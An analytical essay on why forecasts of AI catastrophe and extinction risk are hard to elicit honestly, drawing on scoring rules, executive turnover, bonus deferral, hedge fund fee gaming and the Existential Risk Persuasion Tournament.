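We can therefore learn a lot from a long enough record. Thomas works through an estimate based on the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has survived. Surviving that long is a million times more likely if the natural extinction hazard is one in 100 million a year than if it is 7 in 100,000 a year. The record is much weaker evidence about advanced AI, which has existed for only a few of those years.

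### Deadlines and yearly questions

A question about whether an AI model will pass a particular exam by next June resolves soon enough that the forecaster still wants the reward. Other questions can take decades to resolve. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. People would probably be around to settle that question, but the long wait still weakens the incentive to report honestly.

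The tournament also asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger says that experts put it at 6% and that superforecasters, who have the best records in earlier tournaments, put it at 1%. Unlike a question that simply resolves late, this one can only ever resolve as "no", because extinction would leave nobody to record a "yes".

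Asking about extinction every year doesn't help either. Suppose one forecaster says 1% each year, another says 0.1%, and both are graded with the logarithmic score. The second forecaster gains 0.009 points on the first each year without an extinction, and leads by 0.27 after thirty years. If the question were about a bank failure, and the true hazard were 1% a year, the bank would sooner or later fail, and she would lose 2.3 points relative to the first forecaster, more than her lead. But nobody would be left to score the forecasts after an extinction, so her lead on that question can only grow.

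Her lead is still legitimate evidence for someone who only wants to learn from the scores. The 0.009 points are the logarithm of 1.009, and a year without a catastrophe is 1.009 times as likely under the lower hazard as under the higher one. But a forecaster who wants to win can predict the direction of the lead before the contest starts, whatever she believes about the hazard.

### Are such probabilities too unreliable to use?

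Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore these estimates. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic using past cases, a theory, or her own judgment. Insurers have records of past car accidents, but no past case resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have counted thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Forecasters are left with only their own judgment. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the probability of extinction by AI between 0.25% and 12%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

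Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect from a forecaster's track record that she systematically overestimates rare risks. In their thought experiment, two forecasters, F and G, both know the true probability of every event, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F reports them exactly, while G never reports less than 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring G under the logarithmic rule, and a trillion under the Brier score.

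This overstates the difficulty, because F and G are forecasting different events, and luck in which events each gets affects their scores far more than the small difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, their scores differ only on events with a probability below 1%, and roughly 100,000 questions are enough under either rule. Only about 1,000 of those concern such rare events, so a tournament could drop the rest. It would still need about 1,000 independent questions, whereas Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) report in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the tournaments run for US intelligence agencies asked just over 400 in four years. None of the 1,000 could be about extinction, so anyone using the results would have to assume that skill at forecasting rare floods and bank failures carries over to AI.

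Narayanan and Kapoor also think that the logarithmic score pushes uncertain forecasters toward the high end of their range, because it sets an unlimited penalty for giving zero probability to an event that then happens. That is plausible for bank failures but not for extinction, where forecasters never incur the penalty.

One reader commented under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it. They put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That is a reasonable principle for a government, but it doesn't help anyone estimate the risk.

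Karger defends the numbers more modestly. He told Rodriguez and Harris that people in congressional hearings already assume the risk is big enough to matter, usually without saying how big. Published forecasts make the disagreement visible and let researchers track it, as economists have tracked expectations of inflation for decades. But he admits that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

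A later study that Karger described in the same interview gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support. Its 22 participants each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. The skeptics put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1%, and the worried group put it at 25%. The most useful question that would resolve by 2030 was expected to close only about one percentage point of that gap.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the median of a survey isn't a measurement. Their complaint is about accuracy, but their thought experiment also reveals a problem for a regulator who wants honest reports. If it is this hard to catch a forecaster who rounds every small risk up to 1%, it is also hard to catch a company that believes a risk is 1% and reports 0.1%.

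### Taleb and Tetlock on rare events

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme events, and Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters, have argued about this since writing *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (Taleb and Tetlock, 2013). The paper distinguishes yes/no predictions from real exposures, where the size of the loss varies. A forecaster can be good at predicting whether a war will break out and still have no idea whether it will kill two hundred people or a million.

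In a 2020 paper, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo used this argument to attack what they call the "superforecasting" masquerade. Pandemic deaths are fat-tailed, meaning that a few enormous pandemics account for most of them. They argue that the Brier score suits yes/no questions but is useless for managing such risks, and that waiting for more data is foolish because the evidence arrives with the disaster. Where a risk threatens survival and can spread through a whole system, they want "evidence of no harm" before anyone proceeds.

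Tetlock, Lu and Mellers reply that their tournaments were not designed to measure extreme risks. To avoid questions that were too hard or too easy, the organizers chose ones whose answers seemed to have a 10% to 90% chance of being "yes". The questions also had to resolve soon, to give forecasters quick feedback. Tetlock and colleagues concede that their methods may improve forecasts less as events get rarer, and perhaps eventually not at all. But they argue that Taleb must also judge probabilities, because he admits that some warnings are frivolous, and nobody can dismiss a frivolous warning without judging it improbable. Without such judgments, anyone with a frightening enough story could stop any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider.

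Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, answer with a formula. Let Pₓ be the probability that a loss exceeds x. The expected loss from events above some threshold K is

K · P_K + ∫ Pₓ dx, with the integral running from K to infinity.

Forecasters in tournaments estimate only P_K. Suppose two diseases each have a 1% chance of killing more than a million people, so the first term is 10,000 deaths for both. How much the integral adds depends on how quickly larger death tolls become less likely. If Pₓ falls in proportion to 1/x² for one disease and 1/x^1.1 for the other, the integral adds 10,000 deaths for the first and 100,000 for the second. A perfect forecast of P_K would still be 1% for both. For pandemics, Taleb and colleagues estimate an exponent below 1, which would make the integral infinite if the size of the world's population didn't limit the death toll.

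This is a strong objection to a forecast that a catastrophe will kill *at least* a tenth of humanity. It is a much weaker objection to a forecast of extinction, because no death toll could be larger. Extinction is a yes/no event, and its probability is the number a regulator wants.

Taleb and Tetlock still disagree about track records, but their positions are closer than they sound. Taleb denies that success on ordinary questions is evidence of success on extreme ones, while Tetlock and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether it is. They describe their critics as warning that it could take centuries to find out which forecasters are well calibrated on extreme events, and that even then the answer would rest on a single run of history. In reply, they offer no faster test but argue that governments will have to decide in the meantime which dangers to prepare for, and that those decisions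 will rest on probabilities whether or not anyone writes them down.

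## Reporters who leave before the outcome is known

After many disasters, regulators, courts and money would still work, so someone could check an old forecast and pay for it. But the forecaster may have left the job years earlier. This weakens the incentive to report honestly even on risks that don't threaten extinction, such as bank failures and dam collapses.

Suppose the chief executive of an AI company believes that a serious but survivable accident has a 1% chance of happening each year, and she expects to stay in her post for four years. The chance that the accident happens before she leaves is 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%. Over thirty years the chance is 26%, so about 85% of the thirty-year risk comes after she leaves.

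Suppose a reporter gets a $10 million bonus for a launch that an honest report would prevent, and would lose $100 million in shares and future pay if the accident happened while she was in charge. If she stays four years, her expected loss is $3.9 million, so she gains by understating the risk. Over thirty years it would be $26 million, and she would do better to report honestly.

Scoring her forecast doesn't help if the board does it on the day she leaves. Suppose the board asks for the probability of an accident within thirty years, then calculates her Brier score after four years based on whether one has happened. She gets the best expected score by reporting 3.9%, the probability of an accident within four years. The board could ask about the next four years instead, which would give her a good reason to answer truthfully, but it might learn little about the years after that. Suppose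 the hazard is instead 0.1% a year for four years, then rises to 1% as more powerful systems come into use. Her honest four-year answer is 0.4%. A board that assumed a constant hazard would calculate a thirty-year probability of 3%, but the true figure is 23%.

### How long people stay at AI companies

Figures on turnover at AI companies mostly cover engineers or staff in general, with no separate tenure for executives or safety researchers. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports how many people hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still at their company two years later, as measured by the venture capital firm SignalFire: 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If those rates held, half of the hires would be gone after about six years at Anthropic and three and a half at OpenAI.

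Fortune (2026) reports that Google DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. That ratio also falls when a company hires less, so it doesn't measure how long people stay.

Some senior people leave much sooner. By August 2026, four co-founders of the startup Thinking Machines had left within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Barret Zoph left the same company in January, rejoined OpenAI, and by June was leaving OpenAI again, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). These are the cases that make the news. Some other departures are protests over safety, which raise a different problem. Four years is a reasonable guess for the example, though some founders will stay far longer.

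### Career concerns

An executive who leaves takes her reputation with her, and later employers might pay more for someone with a record of good judgment. Holmström (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, studied how well the prospect of higher future pay motivates managers. In his model, a manager's output each year is the sum of her talent, her effort and luck, and employers see only the total. They pay her in advance what they expect her to produce. Extra effort therefore earns her nothing this year, but a good result raises their opinion of her talent, which raises her future wages.

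Her incentive depends on how much employers learn from each result. Let β be the value today of a dollar she will receive next year, and let μ be the weight employers keep on their old opinion when a new result comes in. Once μ has settled at a steady level, an extra dollar of output is worth this much to her in future wages:

β(1 − μ) / (1 − βμ)

If β is 0.9 and employers give the old opinion half the weight, she gains 82 cents. If they give it 90% of the weight she gains 47 cents, and at 99% only 8 cents. (Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*, fixed some mathematical errors in the model, but the results stayed qualitatively the same.)

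The model is about effort, but the same difficulty arises with risk reports. Employers learn little about a small hazard from a few years without a catastrophe, so they have hardly any reason to change their opinion of the executive who estimated it.

Holmström also found that career concerns can make managers too cautious, which seems to contradict the story of the reckless chief executive. Suppose employers think there is a 50% chance that a manager is talented, and she can propose a project that succeeds 80% of the time for talented managers and 40% of the time for others. Success would raise their estimate to 67%, and failure would cut it to 25%. The estimate would still average 50%, so a manager who dislikes risk would rather not propose the project, and she tells her superiors that she found nothing worth investing in.

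Holmström's manager is still building her career when the project fails, which gives her a reason to be cautious. If the failure comes ten years later, under someone else, the project is hardly a test of her, so she loses that reason but still gets her launch bonus.

### Deferred bonuses and clawbacks

After the financial crisis of 2007–08, regulators concluded that banks had paid their staff too early. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp recount in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (2021) that the Financial Stability Board, an international body, adopted principles in 2009 meant to curb the risk-taking that bonuses encouraged. They also quote Mark Carney of the Bank of England, who complained that pay schemes had "overvalued the present and heavily discounted the future".

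Many countries now require deferral, where a bank holds back part of a bonus for several years and can cancel it if something goes wrong. Some also require clawback, where the banker must return money she has already received. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's policy statement *PS21/25* (2025) requires banks to defer 40% of the first £660,000 of a senior risk-taker's bonus and 60% of the rest. The bank therefore holds back £468,000 of a £1 million bonus, and can release it gradually over four years.

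Some senior managers previously had to wait seven years. The PRA shortened the period partly to help British banks compete for staff. One respondent to its consultation wanted three years, arguing that most bad outcomes appear by then. But the PRA's analysis found that fewer than half came to light within three years and 70% within four, so 30% emerged after the minimum period. Banks have longer to claw back bonuses (five years, or seven for senior managers), according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood.

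Hoffmann and colleagues doubt that rules delaying bankers' bonuses reliably reduce risk. In their model, shareholders expect the government to bail out the bank, which lets them borrow cheaply and gain from dangerous investments. Bankers take too many risks because the shareholders pay them to. If a regulator delays bonuses, the shareholders can raise salaries or change the size of the bonus. The delay works like a tax on incentive pay, and it reduces risk only if it makes rewarding recklessness more expensive relative to rewarding prudence.

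Hoffmann and colleagues find that moderate pay deferral reliably helps when bankers have lucrative offers elsewhere, and that sufficiently long deferral always backfires. Many AI researchers and executives have such offers, so deferring their pay for a few years might make them more careful, but a thirty-year risk would require the kind of long delay that backfires in the model. Hoffmann and colleagues would rather make shareholders put more of their own money into the bank, so that shareholders want prudent staff.

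Some evidence supports judging people over longer periods. Ma, Tang and Gómez (2016) found in *Portfolio Manager Compensation and Mutual Fund Performance* that funds did better when managers' pay depended explicitly on performance, especially over a longer time. But better managers may be more willing to accept such contracts, and a fund's ordinary returns appear much sooner than a rare disaster does.

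### How to look skilled until the crash

Deferring a bonus works only if the losses appear before the bonus is due. In *The Hedge Fund Game*, Foster and Young (2007) showed how a fund manager can exploit this. Their hypothetical manager, Oz, raises $100 million. He sells 111 contracts for $100,000 each. Each contract pays its buyer $1 million if the stock market rises past a level it has a 10% chance of reaching that year. He puts all the money, about $111 million, into government bills that yield 4%.

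There is a 90% chance that Oz owes nothing at the end of the year and the fund has grown to $115.5 million. Otherwise he pays out $111 million and his investors keep $4.5 million. He charges the usual hedge fund fee of 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of returns above a benchmark. Over five years he expects to earn more than $19 million, and he has a 59% chance of finishing without a crash.

Foster and Young proved that this works against any record a skilled manager could produce. Suppose she multiplies her investors' money by x relative to the benchmark, so x is 1.03 if she beats it by 3%. An unskilled manager with w dollars sells contracts that all pay $1 if a certain event occurs. The event has probability 1 − 1/x, so he charges the fair price of 1 − 1/x dollars per contract. To cover c contracts he needs c dollars, and after the sale he has w + c(1 − 1/x), so he can sell c = xw of them.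 With probability 1/x the event doesn't occur and he has xw dollars, the same as the skilled manager. Otherwise he loses everything. His chance of matching a manager who beats the benchmark by 3% a year for ten years is 1/1.03¹⁰, or 74%, and until he crashes nobody can distinguish his record from hers.

Paying him only at the end of the ten years doesn't stop him. If the fee is 20% of the final excess return, and the benchmark doubles in that time, he has a 74% chance of collecting 13.8% of the fund's original value. Making managers invest in their own funds doesn't stop him either, because his expected wealth is still 74% of what the skilled manager would have.

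Any penalty large enough to keep out imitators who don't mind risk also keeps out skilled managers. Suppose each manager has to deposit $100 and forfeits it if the fund crashes. A skilled manager could have turned that $100 into $134 by investing it herself, so she won't run the fund for less than $34. At that fee, an imitator has a 74% chance of gaining $34 and a 26% chance of losing $100, so he breaks even on average.

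Foster and Young (2010) conclude in the published version of *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* that deferring fees and clawing them back won't end this gaming unless investors can also see what the managers are doing with the money.

Some of these imitators sincerely believe in their own skill, and their records look the same as a con artist's. Risk reports have the same problem. A company that understates a small hazard profits from its launches and will probably go a decade without a catastrophe, whether its executives lied or were mistaken.

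### Forecasts scored 25 years later

Late outcomes can still show who was accurate. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, revisited forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. Both sets of forecasters estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 forecasters also answered 40 questions about border changes and secession. By 2022 the researchers could score every answer, and they compared specialists in each subject with other well-educated forecasters.

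| Average Brier score (lower is better) | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: always predicting no change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: always predicting no change | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

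At 25 years, the nuclear specialists had given an average probability of 72% to the cases where the event happened and 9% to the rest. On borders, specialists did no better than anyone else. The samples were small, and Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance. They also made forecasters answer in steps of ten percentage points and round anything close to zero down to zero. As a result, 65% of the answers were zero, and nobody could tell a forecaster who believed 1% from one who believed 0.1%.

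Long horizons also lead to honest mistakes. A hazard of 1% a year adds up to 63% over a century, but people tend to stay too close to their first estimate. Most forecasters who put the five-year risk at 10% or more gave lower figures for 10 and 25 years than a constant hazard would imply. A chief executive who thinks mainly about her own four years in the job could understate the thirty-year risk without meaning to.

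The 1997 group also estimated the chance of nuclear war. The specialists put the chance within 25 years at 11% on average, and the others put it at 18%. There was no nuclear war, so the specialists scored better. If one had broken out by 2007, the specialists' average logarithmic penalty for the 10- and 25-year forecasts would have been 3.21, against 2.63 for the others. The group's hundred-year forecasts run until 2097.

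The study is much weaker evidence about incentives than about accuracy. The researchers promised anonymity, so nobody's career depended on the results, and no forecaster could earn a launch bonus by giving a low number. Someone also had to write precise questions and keep the answers for decades. As the grant-maker Open Philanthropy points out, many old forecasts are too vague to score, and others depend on statistics that nobody reliably collects any more.

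### Keeping someone responsible for thirty years

The chief executive's incentives would improve if she had money at stake for longer. If the company deferred her last bonus for four years after she leaves, the chance that the accident happens in time to cost her money would rise from 3.9% to 7.7%. A seven-year clawback would raise it to 10.5%. The company would have to hold her money for the full thirty years to cover the whole 26% risk. At 5% interest, $1 million paid in thirty years is worth about $231,000 today, so the deferred payment would have to be over four times as large to match a launch bonus she receives now. The company also can't claw back money she has already spent.

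Making the company liable is more promising for survivable disasters, because a company can outlast several chief executives. If it will have to pay decades later for a misleading report, its shareholders have a reason to reward honesty now. Shareholders who plan to sell early would also lose money, as long as buyers noticed the liability and paid less for the shares. But a company with $100 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can pay for only a tenth of it. The regulator would have to require enough capital or insurance to cover the rest.

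The regulator could also give the chief executive a certificate that pays out in thirty years according to her Brier score, and let her sell it when she leaves. If the buyers share her view of the hazard, the price reflects all thirty years, and her best report is the honest 26%. But if she expects them to put the risk over the remaining 26 years at only 5%, her best report is 8.7%, because she is partly forecasting what the buyers will believe. The certificate works well only if buyers have the information and the motive to investigate the risk themselves.

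None of this works for extinction. A certificate would pay only if humanity survived, so buyers would offer the most for one with a report of zero. A chief executive who planned to sell hers would therefore report zero. After an extinction, nobody would be left to receive deferred pay, and a liable company would be gone along with everyone it owed. Even a chief executive who stayed for all thirty years would do best to report zero.

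## Which way the bias runs

Forecasters who can collect a reward only if humanity survives do best by reporting a zero risk of extinction. Yet prominent people in AI give much higher figures. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include disasters short of extinction.

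These figures don't refute the argument, because nobody had offered these people money for an accurate forecast. But they have other things to gain or lose from the numbers they give, which can lead them to report higher risks as well as lower ones.

### Adding a stake to the score

A regulator pays a reporter a fixed fee minus k dollars times her Brier score. She also loses c dollars for each unit of probability she reports, so a report of q costs her cq. If the regulator can pay in every outcome, she picks the q that minimizes

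k[p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] + cq

The derivative is 2k(q − p) + c, which is zero when

q = p − c/(2k)

If k is $1 million and c is $20,000, then c/k is 0.02 and each percentage point she reports costs her $200. If she believes 5%, her best report is 4%. Moving from 5% to 4% lowers her expected payment by $100 and saves her $200. Going to 3% would save her another $200 but lower her expected payment by another $300, so she stops at 4%. This distortion is fairly harmless, since a regulator who knows c can add the missing point back.

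She minimizes k(1 − p)q² + cq instead if the regulator can't pay after a catastrophe. Both terms grow with q, so she reports zero if there is any cost. Without the cost, she would still report zero unless she was certain of the catastrophe. The cost makes her report zero even then, because she saves $200 for every point she leaves off.

Now let her gain from alarm, perhaps because she sells books about the danger. If she earns b dollars for each unit of probability she reports, and the regulator can pay only when the catastrophe doesn't happen, her best report is

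q = b / (2k(1 − p))

At $2,000 a percentage point, b/k is 0.2. She reports 10.5% if she believes the risk is 5%, and 10.1% if she believes it is 1%, so the regulator learns almost nothing about her belief.

| Belief | Loses $200 a point, regulator always pays | Loses $200 a point, regulator pays only survivors | Gains $2,000 a point, regulator always pays | Gains $2,000 a point, regulator pays only survivors |
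|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 11% | 10.1% |
| 5% | 4% | 0% | 15% | 10.5% |
| 20% | 19% | 0% | 30% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 49% | 0% | 60% | 20% |

The lack of settlement lowers reports even when the reporter gains from alarm. A reporter who puts the risk at 5% would report 15% if the regulator could always pay, but reports 10.5% if he can't. Her report is likewise lower for every other belief in the table. Her stake raises the report, but not always above her belief. With these numbers, she exaggerates if she puts the risk below about 11%, but if she puts it at 50%, she reports only 20%.

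A regulator who knew b exactly could work backwards from the report to the belief. In practice, a small mistake about b would make his answer badly wrong. If she gains $2,100 a point and he thinks she gains $2,000, she reports 10.6% when she believes 1%, and he concludes that she believes 5.7%.

Most people also dislike lying, whether or not anyone finds out. If her discomfort from lying is worth h(q − p)² dollars, it works like a Brier score that always settles, because it doesn't depend on what happens later. With no score and no stake, she reports exactly what she believes. Adding a Brier score that the regulator can pay only to survivors makes her report less honest. If k equals h, her best report falls from 5% to 2.6%.

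### Who gains from a low number and who gains from a high one

An AI company that reports a high risk may face stricter rules, delayed launches, compliance fees, lawsuits and nervous investors. Governments have already shown that they can impose such costs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a survey that closed on June 10, in which the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days later, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. (Anthropic had already released them, so the order didn't count as a "yes".)

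A high risk estimate can bring attention, funding, influence and recruits. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", his post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios. Safety researchers find it easier to raise money if donors think the danger is large. A high estimate can also benefit a company that presents itself as more careful than its competitors. Anthropic's founders told prospective shareholders they had started the company in large part to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*.

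Securities law can reverse a company's usual incentive to understate risk. Before a company sells shares to the public, it must disclose the risks to investors, who may sue if it leaves out something important. An extra warning does the company little harm. Ortutay counts 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page filing of October 2026, against 38 pages out of more than 250 for SpaceX. A chart in Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts Anthropic's risk factors at 69,800 words, against 15,600 for Meta's when it went public. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic's filing mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

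But a risk factor doesn't have to state a probability. A company that believes the risk is 0.01% and one that believes it is 10% could publish the same sentence, so the length of the filing is weak evidence of what Anthropic believes.

A person's stake also depends on which risk they are talking about. ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% but called the risk from existing models "low". These statements are consistent because he was worried about what AI might become once it improves itself. A high estimate for an existing model could stop a company from selling it, but a high estimate for the next decade threatens no particular product. A company that wanted to sound both alarmed and safe to buy from would therefore say the same two things as an honest researcher who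 expects the danger to grow.

### Is the alarm a sales pitch?

Many critics think AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products look powerful. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that insiders who warn of extinction are telling the public that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Serazio, a professor of communication, makes a similar case in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He argues that companies that have taken enormous sums from investors need to seem to own the most powerful technology in history, and that an AI able to end civilization would also seem able to handle routine work such as email.

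Other critics suspect a political motive. They think Anthropic and OpenAI want regulation that would protect them from smaller competitors, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

Coxon anticipated the charge, writing "This is not a marketing stunt" and adding that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. Hubinger publicly agreed that people at Anthropic believe AI could kill everyone. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Fortune (2026) reported that he was posting in a personal capacity. If Coxon is right, even the alarming public statements are biased downward.

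Hubinger's post would also be a strange advertisement, because he wrote that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and isn't clearly on track to get one. Axios compares this to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. Such warnings can also invite regulation that companies dislike. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, which would not help a company planning to build it.

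Serazio's version of the argument survives these objections because it doesn't require anyone to lie. He accepts that the risks can be real, and thinks the warnings help sell AI whether or not the people giving them intend it. But that is a claim about the warnings' effect, and it doesn't show whether the numbers are honest. He also points out that executives and researchers issued much the same warnings in an open letter in March 2023, before hundreds of billions of dollars of further investment. He treats this as a reason for suspicion, but it is also some evidence that Anthropic's people didn't invent the alarm for its share sale.

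Some of the better evidence that the insiders are sincere comes from Marcus, who thinks they're wrong. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he dismisses the prospect of extinction by 2030, but he credits Coxon with showing what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, because Coxon had worked at the two companies for about three years.

Coxon's resignation makes his sincerity more plausible, because he gave up a job, but it is poor evidence of what the typical employee believes. People who think the risk is tiny have no reason to resign over it, so departures will make a company's staff look more worried than they are. Hubinger and Marks still work there, so their statements are less subject to this bias, but they chose to speak and others didn't, so they may not be typical either. The marketing argument identifies a real stake, but there is little evidence that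 these particular people are insincere, though they could be sincere and badly mistaken.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Public statements come from people who choose to make them, but the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, put the same questions to 169 people. About half were superforecasters and half were experts in subjects such as AI and nuclear weapons. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants debated 59 questions, first making their own forecasts, then joining teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and later arguing with the other group. The Forecasting Research Institute gave prizes for persuasive written reasons, and on questions about years after 2030 it rewarded people for predicting other participants' forecasts.

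Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians. Here, "catastrophe" means AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" includes any fall in population to below 5,000.

| Median probability | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
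| AI extinction: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. Four months of discussion did little to narrow the gap.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the strongest believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future, but not about the near future. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely as embarrassing feedback became less likely.

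That fits poorly with the claim that unscorable questions produce low reports, because here the lack of feedback seems to have gone with high ones. The model with stakes can account for high reports too. Suppose a forecaster gains standing among her friends worth $200 to her for each percentage point she adds to her forecast, and expects a well-publicized score worth $1 million per Brier point on near-term questions. She exaggerates by one percentage point. If she discounts the same score to a tenth of its value in every outcome on distant questions, she exaggerates by ten. A superforecaster who enjoys a reputation for debunking dramatic predictions could report too low for the same reason. One participant, commenting on the results, suspected both biases.

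Honest disagreement could produce the same pattern. In the 22-person study that Karger described to Rodriguez and Harris, the median skeptic and the median worried participant both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the skeptics by 2450. The worried group gave a 40% chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, and the skeptics gave 30%. The participants understood each other's arguments well enough to summarize them. People who hold these views will tend to agree about the next few years and disagree about 2100, whatever their incentives.

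The near-term agreement between AI experts and superforecasters covered 45 shorter-run indicators, but not the catastrophe itself. The experts' median forecast for a catastrophe by 2030 was 35 times the superforecasters', compared with less than six times for 2100. Only the absolute difference between the medians grows with the time horizon.

Selection probably explains part of it. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long treated extinction as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. They also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who remained may have been unusually open to strange ideas. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025)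 reports that in another survey, the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. This could be because studying the subject makes people worry or because worried people choose to study it.

If AI experts were inflating the danger to promote their field, their estimates would probably stand out. They do in percentage points, but much less as a ratio to the superforecasters' estimates. The nuclear experts' median for extinction by nuclear war was 0.55%, over seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear and biological risks. That looks more like a general difference in outlook than an attempt to promote AI, though nuclear experts also want funding and could have a similar motive to exaggerate. Participants also had little publicity to gain inside the tournament, where one remembered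 his teammates as mostly anonymous usernames.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey is some evidence that superforecasters don't simply favor low numbers. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median expert gave 62%. Such an event would leave plenty of people alive to resolve the question. Experts' estimates also depended heavily on how fast they assumed AI would improve. They put the chance of a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow until 2030, and 10% if it is rapid. Sincere disagreement about the pace of progress could therefore account for a fivefold gap even if incentives had no effect.

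The wording of a question can affect people's answers more than a stake does. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction in odds instead of percentages, their estimates were about a million times lower. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be smaller for experts and superforecasters, who are more used to such questions. Both groups answered in percentages, so the wording explains the gap between them only if it affected one group more. Still, the wording effect is a good reason not to treat a median of 3% as a precise measure of what anyone believes.

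I think selection and honest differences in outlook are the most likely explanations for most of the gap. The tournament wasn't designed to separate them from the effects of missing feedback. That would require asking similar people the same question, with only some of them expecting to be scored. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the questions that resolved by mid-2025, so accuracy so far doesn't settle which group to trust.

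### Scoring rules that favor alarm

Opponents of penalizing underestimates of existential risk more heavily than overestimates also worry that this skewed scoring would damage forecasters' credibility. Karger and colleagues share that worry, but they expect people who think a catastrophe is imminent to support skewed scoring, overestimate the risk, and insist that the overestimates are their true beliefs.

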